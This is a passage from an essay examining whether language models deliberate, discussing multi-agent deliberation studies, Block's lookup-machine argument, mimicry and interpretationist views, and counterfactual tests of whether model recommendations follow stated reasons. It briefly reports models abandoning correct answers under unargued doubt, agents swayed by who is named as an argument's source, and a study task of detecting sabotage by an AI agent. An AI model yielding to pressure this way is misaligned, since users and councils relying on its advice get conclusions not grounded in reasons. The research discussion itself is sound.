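The instructions may well explain why. They included the line "Adopt this viewpoint consistently in both survey responses and deliberation contributions." Flechtner had clustered people by their considerations alone so that the agents would work out their own preferences, but he also included in each description the policies that the viewpoint would support or oppose. An agent that followed its instructions would therefore keep its policy preferences and change its ratings only on considerations that the description left open, which is roughly what happened. This result doesn't show whether a model can change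 its preferences when it hasn't been instructed to keep them. Flechtner calls the pilot diagnostic rather than confirmatory. A fairer test would start the agents with these viewpoints but leave them free to adopt others.

### Single models compared with people who had deliberated

Flechtner also draws on a 2025 study in which Kreia Umbelino and Veri gave DRI surveys to 54 models one at a time. They compared the answers with those of 526 people who had already deliberated, across 24 cases. The models scored 0.18 on average and the people 0.34 (p < 0.0001). People scored higher in 19 of the 24 cases, but they consistently outperformed only 23 of the models. The other 31 were on a par with them on average. Larger, newer and reasoning models did not do systematically better.

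This comparison favours the human participants. A model's score depends on how well its answers fit those of the participants, who had just spent the forum building a shared understanding of the issue. The models had neither taken part nor received a transcript. A sensible person who had not attended might also get a low score. Researchers could find out how much of the gap is due to this by giving the survey to such people and scoring them in the same way. Flechtner recognises part of the problem when he describes the result as a baseline rather than a ceiling.

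Veri and Niemeyer's *Triage Against the Machine*, which also used the index, reached an even harsher verdict. It reports that on the regulation of human genome editing AI "dramatically fails to match human deliberation", mostly because AI does not integrate the relevant considerations as people do. But these studies come from a small circle of researchers. Niemeyer and Veri helped to develop the DRI, and Flechtner works at the Centre for Democracy Aarau, according to the University of Zurich's page *Maurice Flechtner*. The centre's project description, also titled *Triage against the Machine*, predicted that models might struggle because they lack social and contextual adaptability. Predicting a result is legitimate, but it would be good to have replications by people who expected a different one.

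### Whether failing the test shows that models don't deliberate

Flechtner's argument can be set out as follows:

1. A system deliberates only if it argues well, discussion raises its DRI, and its participants start from different perspectives.
2. Groups of current language models argue well, but discussion does not reliably raise their DRI, and their perspectives are too similar.
3. So the claim that current language models deliberate is unwarranted.

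The conclusion follows from the premises. The second premise is reasonably well supported for the models and prompts he used, more so for diversity than for the DRI. The first premise is weaker, and each of its parts is open to doubt.

Good manners are probably not necessary for deliberation. A family that shouts and interrupts while deciding whether to sell a farm may still weigh the decision carefully. A group can probably also deliberate without raising its DRI, since scores fell in some human forums. Flechtner thinks models start with a shared framework because they learnt from similar text. If he is right, their scores would start high and have little room to rise, so a small gain would not show that they had reasoned badly.

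A different problem is that good deliberators can fail the diversity requirement. Suppose Ruth is a very good juror who listens closely, notices which witness contradicts which, and changes her mind when she should. A machine makes four exact copies of her, and the five Ruths discuss a policy question. They share the same memories and opinions, so their diversity is close to zero, and their DRI starts near 1 and can't rise. They fail both measures that the models failed, even though Ruth is as good at deliberating as before.

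So the test measures something about the group that may not be true of its members. The results are good evidence that five instances of a model make a poor citizens' assembly, which matters to anyone who wants to simulate a public debate with such a group. They don't show that a language model cannot weigh reasons. Flechtner sometimes moves from the first conclusion to the second. For example, he argues that when a chatbot considers both sides of a question for a user, it lacks the capacity that this would normally indicate. But the resident who asked about closing the bridge was talking to one model, and a single human adviser would not have to differ from herself to show that she had this capacity.

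Even groups may need diversity only to deliberate *well*, not to deliberate at all. Flechtner describes diversity as constitutive of deliberation's epistemic value, a claim about what makes deliberation worthwhile. The five engineers who needed a bus driver to find the solution had already deliberated before she spoke.

### Poor performance or missing ability

An excellent pianist may play badly on a broken piano, so a poor performance on one tells us little about the player's competence. Niemeyer and colleagues use this distinction between performance and competence to defend ordinary citizens against critics of democracy, who cite surveys in which people reason poorly about politics. They argue that the ability to reason well is latent in everyday life and that people use it when the conditions are right. In their forums, the condition that mattered most was group building.

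If this excuses people's poor performance, it should also excuse models'. The agents in DelibSim had no group building and no experts to question, only two rounds of discussion and a few sentences of instructions. Their gain of 0.029 is below the 0.06 average for human forums with less group building, but much closer to it than to the 0.20 of the best-prepared forums.

The survey's format might also have hidden an ability. The instructions allowed only ratings and rankings, so a model without extended reasoning had to rate up to 40 statements without writing anything out first. In Lee's experiment, a small model corrected far more of its wrong answers when it could write a long reply. However, reasoning models can reason before they answer a survey, and in Kreia Umbelino and Veri's study they did no better than the other models.

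Before the second survey, DelibSim also showed each agent its own earlier answers, whereas a person is unlikely to remember how she rated each of 40 statements. In simulated debates run by Jang and colleagues, about half the agents changed sides when they were not reminded of their starting position. Adding a single line restating it sharply reduced the number of changes in all six models. DelibSim did tell its agents to update their answers in light of the discussion, which encourages change, so the combined effect of the reminder and the instruction is hard to judge.

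These points matter because Flechtner's inference depends on the models having failed "under favourable conditions". He acknowledges that he tested only ordinary models with standard prompts, and that models fine-tuned for deliberation, models with access to documents, or mixed groups of people and models might do better. He also notes that he used only 12 topics, that replication outside Western and especially Australian settings would help, and that theorists who care mainly about counting preferences fairly might choose different measures.

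On the other hand, defenders of models cannot explain away every bad result by appealing to an ability that nobody has managed to elicit. If they claim that a model has an ability, they should at some point find conditions in which the model demonstrates it. A council that plans to use an ordinary chatbot with an ordinary prompt also needs to know how it performs under those conditions, so Flechtner's results are more relevant to the council than what a better set-up might achieve.

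### A case in which discussion did help

Discussion improved the answers of the mixed groups of small models that Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues studied in September 2026. The groups estimated the number of disks in jars, judged 100 conference papers, looked for sabotage by an AI agent and forecast 44 results at the football World Cup. They beat the average of their members' first answers in all four domains. For the jars, the typical error fell from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5. The discussing groups beat the separate forecasts for 31 of the 44 football results.

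This result does not contradict Flechtner's, because accuracy and consistency are different. Counting the disks in a jar shows how accurate an estimate was, but no count can settle whether a town should close its bridge. After talking, a group could estimate jars better without its members' preferences becoming more consistent with their considerations, or the reverse.

The gain might not come from weighing reasons. Google's model alone did better on the jars than the mixed groups did, so a group could beat its own average by moving towards its best member. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found that models improved less when they received the others' estimates without any discussion than when they talked. The messages, which averaged seven words, therefore carried something useful, but it may have been a reason or only a show of confidence.

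The groups of copies that Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested bear more directly on Flechtner's argument. Discussion did not help any group made up of three instances of one company's model, although the same models took part in the mixed groups that did improve. This is close to a real version of the five Ruths, in which a group of copies failed because of its composition, and the failure did not show what its members could do in other groups. It also supports Flechtner's view that diversity matters. However, in three of the four domains the best single model was more accurate than the mixed groups. Which model was best varied by domain, and they tested only small models.

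### A comparison with a real deliberative poll

Also in September 2026, Jang and colleagues compared simulated discussions with a real one. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before it received information, again after presentations and study materials, and finally after three days of deliberation.

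For each of six models, Jang and colleagues built 498 agents, giving each one the recorded age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated for three rounds in 83 groups of six. In a control condition, the "sealed monologue", each agent wrote the same number of contributions but saw only its own.

| Share in favour of resuming (%) | Before information | After information | After discussion | After monologue |
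|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |
| Range of all six models | 28.7 to 89.0 | 34.0 to 63.3 | 30.6 to 49.1 | 27.9 to 48.6 |

The real panel ended with a clear majority for resuming construction. With all six models, most agents that chose a side favoured halting it. The models had information about how the real poll had ended, but giving the plant a fictional name brought none of them more than two percentage points closer to the panel.

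These figures show that the simulation was a poor guide to what the Korean public would decide, but they are much weaker evidence about deliberation. A group of thoughtful people from another country might also have decided to halt construction. The human session was also far richer, with expert presentations, questions and moderators. The panel's overall share hardly changed during the three days, but many members may have switched sides in opposite directions. The organisers did not release the individual answers that would show this.

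The monologues are more informative, because people who deliberate together should be influenced by what the others say. In each model, the final share after discussion was within nine points of the share after monologues. In separate debates on Korean environmental and family policy, 35–50% of agents changed sides, but in five of the six models the groups' final positions were nearly the same when the agents could not see one another's contributions. Jang and colleagues did find some influence from other agents, equal to about a third of an agent per group of six beyond the variation between repeated runs.

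Jang and colleagues also presented the agents with the same argument under different labels. Fewer agents changed sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no named source. When it was attributed to the agent's own previous turn, between 81 and 93% changed sides, although that attribution does not make the argument any better. The agents may have been trying to stay consistent with what they took to be their own words, but Jang and colleagues did not test what caused the effect.

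DelibSim has no monologue condition. Its survey-only agents wrote nothing between the two surveys, while its discussing agents both heard others and wrote about the topic themselves. Even the small gain of 0.029 might therefore have come from each agent's own writing. Running the same topics with sealed monologues would show whether it did.

Discussion helped in one of the two September studies and made little difference in the other, which may be because the groups were formed differently. Jang and colleagues, who found little difference, formed each group from a single model with different profiles. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found that mixed groups improved, but they also found no benefit when a model talked to copies of itself. The copies wrote as much as the mixed groups did, so extra writing probably doesn't explain the improvement. A reasonable reading of both studies is that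 models gain little from reading what they would have written anyway, and more from reading what a different model writes. Neither study used the DRI, so they don't show whether mixed groups would also reason more consistently about a question like the bridge.

### Tools and epistemic agents

Flechtner recommends using language models in public decisions as tools and not as epistemic agents, whose contributions would carry weight of their own. People would still weigh the considerations themselves, but a model might summarise documents for an assembly, translate, organise meetings, flag personal attacks or point out what a participant has overlooked.

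This advice needs less support than the claim that models cannot deliberate. A council can reasonably refuse to count a model's recommendation as a considered opinion simply because nobody has shown that it is one. So the example of the five Ruths doesn't undermine the advice, even if it undermines that claim.

As Flechtner makes clear, the distinction depends on how people treat the output, not on how sophisticated the system is. He suggests that users who try to argue with a model or persuade it are already treating it as an epistemic agent. That seems too strict. A law student might argue with a chatbot to find the weak points in her case without believing that the chatbot has a view of its own.

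Speaking for absent people is a harder case. Some researchers propose that a model could represent a group missing from a discussion, such as patients who depend on the ambulance route. If the model only suggests what these patients might say, and somebody then asks them, it is a tool. If its contribution replaces theirs, the council is relying on it to weigh matters as they would. Jang and colleagues found a strong reason not to do this. Their simulated Koreans' answers differed from the real survey results by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. They are more hopeful about using simulated debates to raise arguments for people to examine, though they had no data to test how well those arguments cover what people think.

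A model that is treated as a tool can still do harm. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied models that facilitated group discussions, which is close to the supporting role that Flechtner recommends. Participants preferred these facilitators mainly because they seemed inclusive, but participation did not become more equal. The facilitators also steered the groups' decisions, and participants trusted the process more in the conditions where this happened. *DeliberationBench* also found that ordinary conversations with models shifted people's views on policy. A council that lets a model chair its meetings but gives it no say in the decision should therefore still check whether the chairing changes its decisions.

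## Whether any behaviour could be sufficient evidence

Behaviour could be good evidence of deliberation even if deliberating is more than behaving in a certain way. Footprints in fresh snow are excellent evidence that somebody walked there, because hardly anything else makes them, even though a walk is more than a trail of footprints. Some well-known arguments about machines concern only what thinking is, while others concern only what we may infer from behaviour.

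### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever. He starts from the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk in private to a short program he had written, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father". Block therefore drops the judge and gives his opponents a better definition, on which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Someone who is paralysed, or who prefers to seem stupid, still has this capacity.

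He then describes a machine. English has a finite number of words, so only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour. Suppose a large team with a huge grant writes down all of those in which one side's contributions make sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far, and so on. Block argues as follows:

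1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, then anything with this capacity is intelligent.
2. A lookup machine of this kind is logically possible, and it would have the capacity.
3. It would not be intelligent.
4. So intelligence is not the capacity to reply sensibly.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every witty reply it gives. He compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but we can learn nothing about his ability from them.

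Block allows that a thinker could work differently from people. He says that if we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, it would be chauvinism to deny them intelligence just because their minds worked differently. His argument denies intelligence only to systems whose processing is as crude as the lookup machine's.

The machine could hold the whole conversation about the bridge, including the concession about ambulances. If the resident had mentioned an ambulance museum instead, it would have gone on recommending closure, because the team would have written a sensible reply to that remark too. Its recommendations would vary with the considerations as a careful adviser's would. But the team would have done any weighing, perhaps years before. So the argument seems to show, for deliberation as well, that a system can behave as if it deliberates without doing so.

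A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If that is right, the example doesn't show that processing matters. One could look for a difference in the machine's behaviour, such as its ignorance of this week's news, but Block answers that the team could imitate an intelligent castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years.

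### The size of the table

An obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block starts from an old estimate that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500},$$

whereas the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms.

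Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. This is a good answer if the question is what intelligence is, because a single conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. Defining a bachelor as an unmarried man under three metres tall would be wrong even if no man ever grew that tall.

But the reply doesn't show that behaviour is poor evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on what could actually have produced the words, and no table of that size exists. A lookup machine would be certain to converse sensibly, but the probability that we are talking to one is practically zero before the conversation starts and remains so afterwards. The size objection therefore doesn't refute Block's conclusion about the nature of intelligence, but it does mean that his machine is no reason to dismiss the evidence of a real conversation.

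A trained network is too small to be a table of whole conversations. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each, or $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits. At about ten bits a word, a conversation of 2,000 words takes up 20,000 bits, so the model would have room for fewer than a billion of them. It must therefore use the same machinery for an enormous number of different conversations. Millière and Buckner similarly point out that models memorise some passages word for word, but can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

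Usually, no programmer thought of the model's reply either. Block says that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is her own even though her parents raised her. A language model learns its weights from data, so it is closer to such a machine than to Aunt Bertha's tapes.

Block mentions only in passing a more realistic rival, a machine with a few small tables and a bag of tricks like Weizenbaum's. Such a machine might do as well as most people, since people misread sentences, get bored and ramble. A network could resemble this machine. Millière and Buckner describe research suggesting that Othello-GPT, a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello, learnt a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules of thumb. They also report that models able to solve advanced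 mathematics problems can fail on variations of the old question about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers.

A model might similarly have one habit of recommending closure when a bridge is unsafe and another of giving way when somebody mentions ambulances. These habits would be enough to produce its replies to the resident, but they would be more likely to fail on an unusual combination, such as ambulances that use the bridge only to reach a car wash. So behaviour can count for or against this rival explanation, though an ordinary conversation may not test it.

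### When a system copies the signs

Suppose the village shop starts selling a gadget that stamps boot marks in snow. Footprints would then be much weaker evidence of a walk, even though they looked the same as before. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, think that something similar has happened to the outward signs of consciousness. Their mimicry argument runs roughly as follows:

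1. In people, certain outward features, such as a friendly greeting, are reliable signs of consciousness.
2. Some robots have these features because their makers modelled them on people, in order to get a reaction from an audience.
3. This explains the features whether or not the robots are conscious.
4. So the features do not justify the conclusion that these robots are conscious, and anyone who draws it needs a further argument.

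The simplest case is a toy that says "hello" when a child presses its stomach. People who say hello are normally conscious, but a recording is enough to explain the toy's greeting. Schwitzgebel and Pober recommend starting from scepticism or uncertainty about whether such systems are conscious, but they do not conclude that the systems lack consciousness.

They recommend the opposite starting point for aliens. They assume that complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation have evolved at least a thousand times in the observable universe. It would be strange luck if we were the only such species, or one of very few, that was also conscious. So if an alien steps out of a spaceship and greets you, you should presume that it is conscious. You should not presume this of a robot that greets you in the same way, because its behaviour was designed to imitate people's rather than having evolved.

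Block thinks a machine's history doesn't affect whether it is intelligent. He says the lookup machine would have been just as unintelligent if it had come together by cosmic accident. Schwitzgebel and Pober address a different question, what we are entitled to infer, and think history does affect that. One could accept both views or only one.

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a related difficulty, which they call the gaming problem. Scientists who want to know whether an animal feels pain look for markers, such as tending a wound. An octopus doesn't learn to tend its wounds from human writing, but a language model has learnt from a vast amount of human writing about feelings, and its training may also have rewarded it for saying things that users find convincing. It could therefore produce the markers whether or not it feels anything, without anyone intending to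 deceive, so the markers don't show which models, if any, have feelings.

### Whether these arguments apply to deliberation

Both arguments were made about consciousness or sentience (the capacity to feel), so each step needs checking before anyone uses them to argue that language models don't deliberate. The first premise of the mimicry argument carries over fairly well. When a person argues well, that is a sign that they have weighed the reasons, though there are many exceptions, such as barristers, who argue the side they are given.

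The second premise holds for pre-training and preference training, but not for training like DeepSeek's, which uses problems with checkable answers. In workshop slides, Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) accept that their argument applies only to AI built on mimicry. Reasoning models are probably a mixed case, because most of their language still comes from imitation, and imitation may shape how they discuss the bridge more than how they solve equations.

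Consciousness and deliberation differ most on the third premise. There is no agreed theory of what a system has to do to be conscious, so it is easy to believe that a system could copy the outward signs of consciousness without having any experience. But on many accounts, deliberation is something a system does with considerations, and it may be impossible to copy its results reliably without deliberating.

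In arithmetic, for example, a device that gave the same answers as an accountant for any list of numbers, including lists nobody had added up before, would have to calculate in some way, whereas a parrot can learn to say "carry the one" without calculating.

The clerk who wrote a memo to get himself a quiet street shows how this might work for deliberation. He can fake deliberation on paper because he chooses which points to discuss. But if a councillor spends an afternoon asking what he would recommend if the detour were twice as long, or if the hospital moved to this side of the river, he can't keep up the pretence without working out what a fair-minded person would say in each case. He can only do that by weighing the considerations. He still hasn't deliberated about his own recommendation, which he settled months ago, but he is now doing most of what deliberation involves.

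So the mimicry argument is strong against some signs of deliberation and much weaker against others. A model can easily copy a phrase such as "on reflection", but it is much harder to produce sensible verdicts on many unfamiliar cases without some process that weighs considerations, even if that process is not much like a human mind.

This reasoning assumes that deliberation is a matter of function alone, which some philosophers would deny. Block imagines a robot containing a very small person who speaks only Chinese and has a Chinese manual describing your psychology. When somebody asks the robot for its favourite philosopher, the person uses the manual to work out what noise you would make in reply, such as "Heraclitus", and the robot makes it. Block suggests that the robot simulates your thinking without thinking your thoughts, though he admits that his argument for this is incomplete.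 Someone who identifies deliberation with its function might reply that the robot and its manual together do deliberate.

If deliberation also requires states that mean something to the reasoner, as Keshet believes, the mimicry argument applies fully to that requirement. It also applies to commitment. People often write "I stand by this recommendation" when they are committed to something, so copying completely explains why a model writes it.

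Here too, the gaming problem affects some signs more than others. Handbooks for scoring discussions and a great deal of advice on writing balanced essays are public, so models have had plenty of opportunity to learn what careful thought looks like in writing. Signs that nobody thought of rewarding should be more reliable evidence. For example, Millière and Buckner report that models are less confident on the logic problems that people take longer to answer. Probably nobody trained the models to show this pattern. But it is only modest evidence that models and people find the same things difficult, because the harder problems may also be rarer in the training data.

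### Turing, Dennett and interpretation

Alan Turing, who proposed the test in 1950, is the best-known advocate of judging machines by what they do. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) interprets him as arguing that we shouldn't assume something can't think merely because it is a machine. The paper quotes Stevan Harnad's version, in which you have written to a pen-pal all your life without meeting him and have no doubt that he has a mind. If he turned out to be a machine, Harnad says, it would be arbitrary to deny him a mind for that reason alone. Turing did not claim that failing the test proves anything. In a passage that Block quotes, he accepts that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail for that reason.

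Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, distinguishes two things the test might show: intelligence and a sign of intelligence. Using language well is a sign of understanding it, and understanding it is a sign of intelligence. He still sides with Turing, because he thinks that what intelligence really is matters less than whether we take a system to be intelligent. This is less helpful to a council, which wants to know whether it would be a mistake to treat the model's advice as a considered opinion. Rapaport also warns that taking a model's output at face value raises the same social and moral problems whether or not the model passes the test.

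On Daniel Dennett's approach, as Grzankowski and colleagues describe it, we are justified in treating something as having beliefs and aims if doing so lets us predict what it will do. They distinguish this from a view they associate with David Lewis and Donald Davidson, on which having a mind consists in being interpretable as largely rational and right about the world. Philosophers call such views interpretationism. On the second, stronger view, if the best interpretation of everything a model did was that it was weighing reasons, then it would be weighing reasons, and so its behaviour would be more than just evidence of deliberation.

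Block's machine is awkward for interpretationists, because anyone could predict its replies by treating it as Aunt Bertha. Dennett responded by adding the condition that the system must produce sensible replies without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block answers that this is a condition on internal processing, so adding it concedes his main point. He also asks whether the system must avoid exponential growth altogether or only postpone it for long enough. People might not meet the first requirement, and some version of his machine might meet the second. This is a good objection to the amended definition, but the amendment is more useful as a rule of thumb for judging real systems, since they all have limited memory and limited time to answer.

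Interpretationism also requires more than one good conversation. The interpretation has to keep predicting the model's behaviour well, and for current models it sometimes predicts badly. If Lee's models had simply been weighing reasons, doubt expressed without an argument should not have made them give up right answers. The agents in the study by Jang and colleagues also should not have responded so differently to the same argument depending on whose name was on it. People are swayed by doubt and by names too, so these failures are not decisive. But in such cases "it tends to give way" or "it stays consistent with its own words" predicts the behaviour better than "it weighs the reasons".

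Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reach a mixed verdict by asking separately about a model's representations and its dispositions to act. They argue that models meet five conditions that philosophers have set for mental representation:

- Their internal states carry information about the world.
- Those states affect the output.
- They support familiar patterns of reasoning.
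- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
- They emerged from a process of selection, namely training.

One example is Othello-GPT, which was trained only on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers could still read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7%.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more tentative about dispositions. Beliefs and desires require stable tendencies to act, and they consider it an open question whether models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. If they are right, the case for consideration is fairly strong, but the case for anything like commitment is unsettled. Their argument also relies on research into models' internal states, so it gives only limited support to judging by conversation alone.

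### Whether an explanation of the behaviour explains it away

Grzankowski and colleagues recommend treating a system that appears to have a mind as having one until we have good reason not to. They examine two ways sceptics try to supply such a reason, one of which is to point to failures. If a pupil does well in her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance in everyone else's, the tutor will suspect she has memorised the answers. Similarly, a model that has a capacity should do well on any task that requires only that capacity, so each failure should lower our confidence that the model has it.

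Some accept that a failure could in principle show that a model can't reason, but warn that it may have another cause. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as three tokens and have no direct access to the letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also make predictable mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah's ark, and nobody concludes from this that they can't reason.

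This defence has a limit when applied to deliberation. A junior official may weigh the case for closing the bridge properly and then give way because her manager looks doubtful. She is still competent, but the advice the council receives no longer depends on her reasons. If a model gives way like this, it may still be able to weigh reasons, but its final recommendation does not result from weighing them.

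Sceptics also appeal to a system's history, as the mimicry argument does. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that neither strategy provides a conclusive case against ascribing mental states to models. Part of the reason may be that training and weighing considerations can both explain the same behaviour. A girl may play good chess because she notices threats, and she may have learned to notice them because her coach praised good moves. Likewise, training may have led a model to produce careful advice by leading it to weigh considerations.

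This doesn't refute Schwitzgebel and Pober, who claim only that copying removes the usual support for an inference. If you learn that somebody was out with the boot-mark gadget last night, you can no longer infer from the marks that anybody walked across the field in the ordinary way, but you can't infer that nobody did either. The disagreement is mainly about where to start when the evidence is weak. Grzankowski and colleagues would readily attribute beliefs and desires to a model, which they think we can understand in undemanding terms, but they are much more cautious about consciousness. Deliberation probably belongs with beliefs if it is a matter of function, but not if it requires the reasoner to grasp its reasons consciously.

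Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reject even the undemanding attributions. They describe a model's output as a random walk on a graph whose points are tokens. The program draws each next token at random, without reference to truth or validity, and true and false continuations come from the same distribution. A conclusion is therefore only where the walk stops, they say, not the result of an evaluation. A larger model estimates the probabilities better, but in their view it still does the same kind of thing.

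The description of the sampling is accurate, but it leaves out almost everything about how the model arrives at the probabilities, which is where any weighing would have to take place. If a woman spelt out her verdict on the bridge by pointing at letters on a board, we could also accurately describe her pointing as a walk on a graph, but that would leave out all her thinking. Concluding from such a description that no thinking took place would be an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Rapaport makes a similar comparison with the brain. He remarks that people, at bottom, just fire neurons, and almost everyone agrees that the firing yields meaning.

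The claim that models treat truth and falsehood alike is more interesting because researchers can investigate it. Results so far give the sceptics some support. Millière and Buckner describe a study of probes, small programs trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. When the researchers tested the probes on negations of the same statements, they did worse than chance. The probes had apparently detected something that was only correlated with truth. But failing to find a general sign of truth with these methods doesn't show that a model has none.

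Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue, independently of the graph, that people can test their judgements against the world. The councillor can walk onto the bridge, hear it creak and see the engineer's expression. A model receives text, which leaves out most of this, so it may mistake a threat such as "say that again and see what happens" for a neutral remark. They concede that newer models are better at recognising tone. The missing information is a reason to doubt how well a model represents the considerations, and so how well it could weigh them, but it is a weaker reason to deny that the model weighs anything. A lighthouse keeper who decides about a distant property from letters alone also lacks most of the facts, and she can still deliberate.

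### Do we judge other people by behaviour alone?

People who think language models deliberate sometimes say that sceptics apply a double standard. They argue that nobody has ever observed another person weighing reasons. We believe the neighbour weighed the case for the bridge because of what she says and does, so they think we should believe the same of a model that produces the same statements.

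The usual reply is that we know much more about the neighbour than what she says. She has a brain like ours, and she learnt to think and talk in roughly the way we did. Each of us also knows that we have sometimes weighed something up and then talked as she does, even if our accounts of our own reasons are not always accurate. We rely on similar background knowledge with Harnad's pen-pal. We have no doubt that he has a mind partly because our letters have always come from humans. If he turns out to be a machine, we lose that assurance, so reconsidering is a response to new information and need not be prejudice.

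But shared biology can't be the whole answer. Block's Martians have neither our biology nor our history, and it still seems right to credit them with intelligence. Schwitzgebel and Pober would similarly presume that aliens are conscious. Nobody built either the neighbour or the Martians to reproduce the signs of human thought, so there is no ready alternative explanation of why they speak sensibly.

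Defenders could answer that people imitate too. Children pick up arguments from their parents, and schools teach pupils to write "on the other hand". This is true, and we already allow for imitation when it is a likely explanation. An examiner who knows that a school has drilled its pupils in a model essay gives them little credit for the opening concession or the balanced final paragraph. She can still look for evidence that they can think, either in places where the essay deals with something the drill could not have covered, or by asking a pupil in person a question that the pupil has not prepared for.

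She would hold a language model to the same standard as a pupil if she asked of both what else could have produced the text, but the results would differ. A pupil has had a few years of practice and can memorise only so many essays, so a few unexpected questions are enough to get beyond what the pupil has prepared. A model has been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so a good answer is less surprising, even when the question seems new to the person asking it. Behaviour could still justify a good deal of confidence that a model weighs reasons, but only over a long series of unfamiliar cases in which its answers depended only on the reasons.

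## Testing whether conclusions follow the reasons

If a model bases its recommendation on the relevant considerations, changing one of them should often change the recommendation, while changing an irrelevant detail should not. Researchers can check this by giving the model several versions of the same case. Much of the recent work concerns moral questions, where a model's answer may sound right regardless of how the model produced it.

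### The facsimile problem

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling the two apart the facsimile problem, because a model may imitate moral reasoning without doing any. A language model's design does not guarantee that the process that produces an answer has the same structure as the reasoning stated in it.

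Well-known dilemmas are poor tests because they are among the texts a model is most likely to have met many times, and so may have memorised. The UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors teaches, says that models have essentially memorised the internet, including the test questions and the commentary on them, but this overstates how much a model can memorise.

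Haas and colleagues propose adversarial evaluations to expose imitation and confirmatory ones to look for evidence of competence. One of their adversarial cases involves artificial insemination within a family, which creates an unusual relationship between the relatives. A model that only matched the case to the nearest familiar one might condemn it as incest, even if the usual reasons against incest did not apply.

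Haas and colleagues also want tests to vary both details that matter and details that don't. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but most people think it is fine if you are planning her surprise party. Whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A competent model's judgement should change when the party is mentioned, but not when the day changes. The format of the question shouldn't matter either, yet Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply.

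An essay from the Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that models handle delicate questions well for millions of users, and that this is itself evidence of a capacity for normative reasoning "of a certain kind". The argument has some force, since no stored list of answers could cover so many conversations. But users rarely ask the same question twice with one reason changed, so we can learn little from even a very large number of good answers about which features of the questions produced them.

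### Changing one reason at a time

An example with invented numbers shows how such a test could work. A researcher describes the ageing bridge to a model and asks whether the council should close it. She asks 100 times because the answers vary. The model usually recommends closure and calls the risk of collapse decisive. She then asks two altered versions of the question 100 times each.

| Version of the question (invented numbers) | Recommendations to close, out of 100 |
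|---|---|
| Original | 70 |
| Risk of collapse left out | 68 |
| "Close" and "keep open" in reverse order | 45 |

A difference of two could easily be chance, but a difference of 25 almost certainly isn't. The recommendation therefore depends on the order of the options, which is irrelevant, and hardly at all on the reason the model calls decisive. This means the model's explanation of its recommendation is wrong, although the recommendation might still depend on some other reason, such as the repair bill.

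Leaving out a sentence doesn't always remove the consideration, because the words "ageing bridge" may suggest a risk of collapse anyway. A better test would add that inspectors have found the deck sound. If recommendations for closure then fall from 70 to 15, while reversing the options leaves them at 69, the recommendation depends on the risk of collapse.

To test for support, the researcher needs to know whether the model responded to what the inspectors' finding means for this bridge or only to the word "sound". She could write instead that inspectors have found the next town's bridge sound. If closure stays near 70, the model probably wasn't reacting to the word alone. But it could still be imitating a pattern without weighing anything, since people who write about safe bridges generally want to keep them open.

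Testing for integration requires changing two things at once. For example, if a council is considering a new bridge, the researcher could vary both whether the project has gone over budget and who has to pay for any overrun.

| Support for the new bridge, out of 100 (invented numbers) | On budget | Over budget | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public pays | 70 | 40 | −30 |
| A private firm pays | 70 | 68 | −2 |

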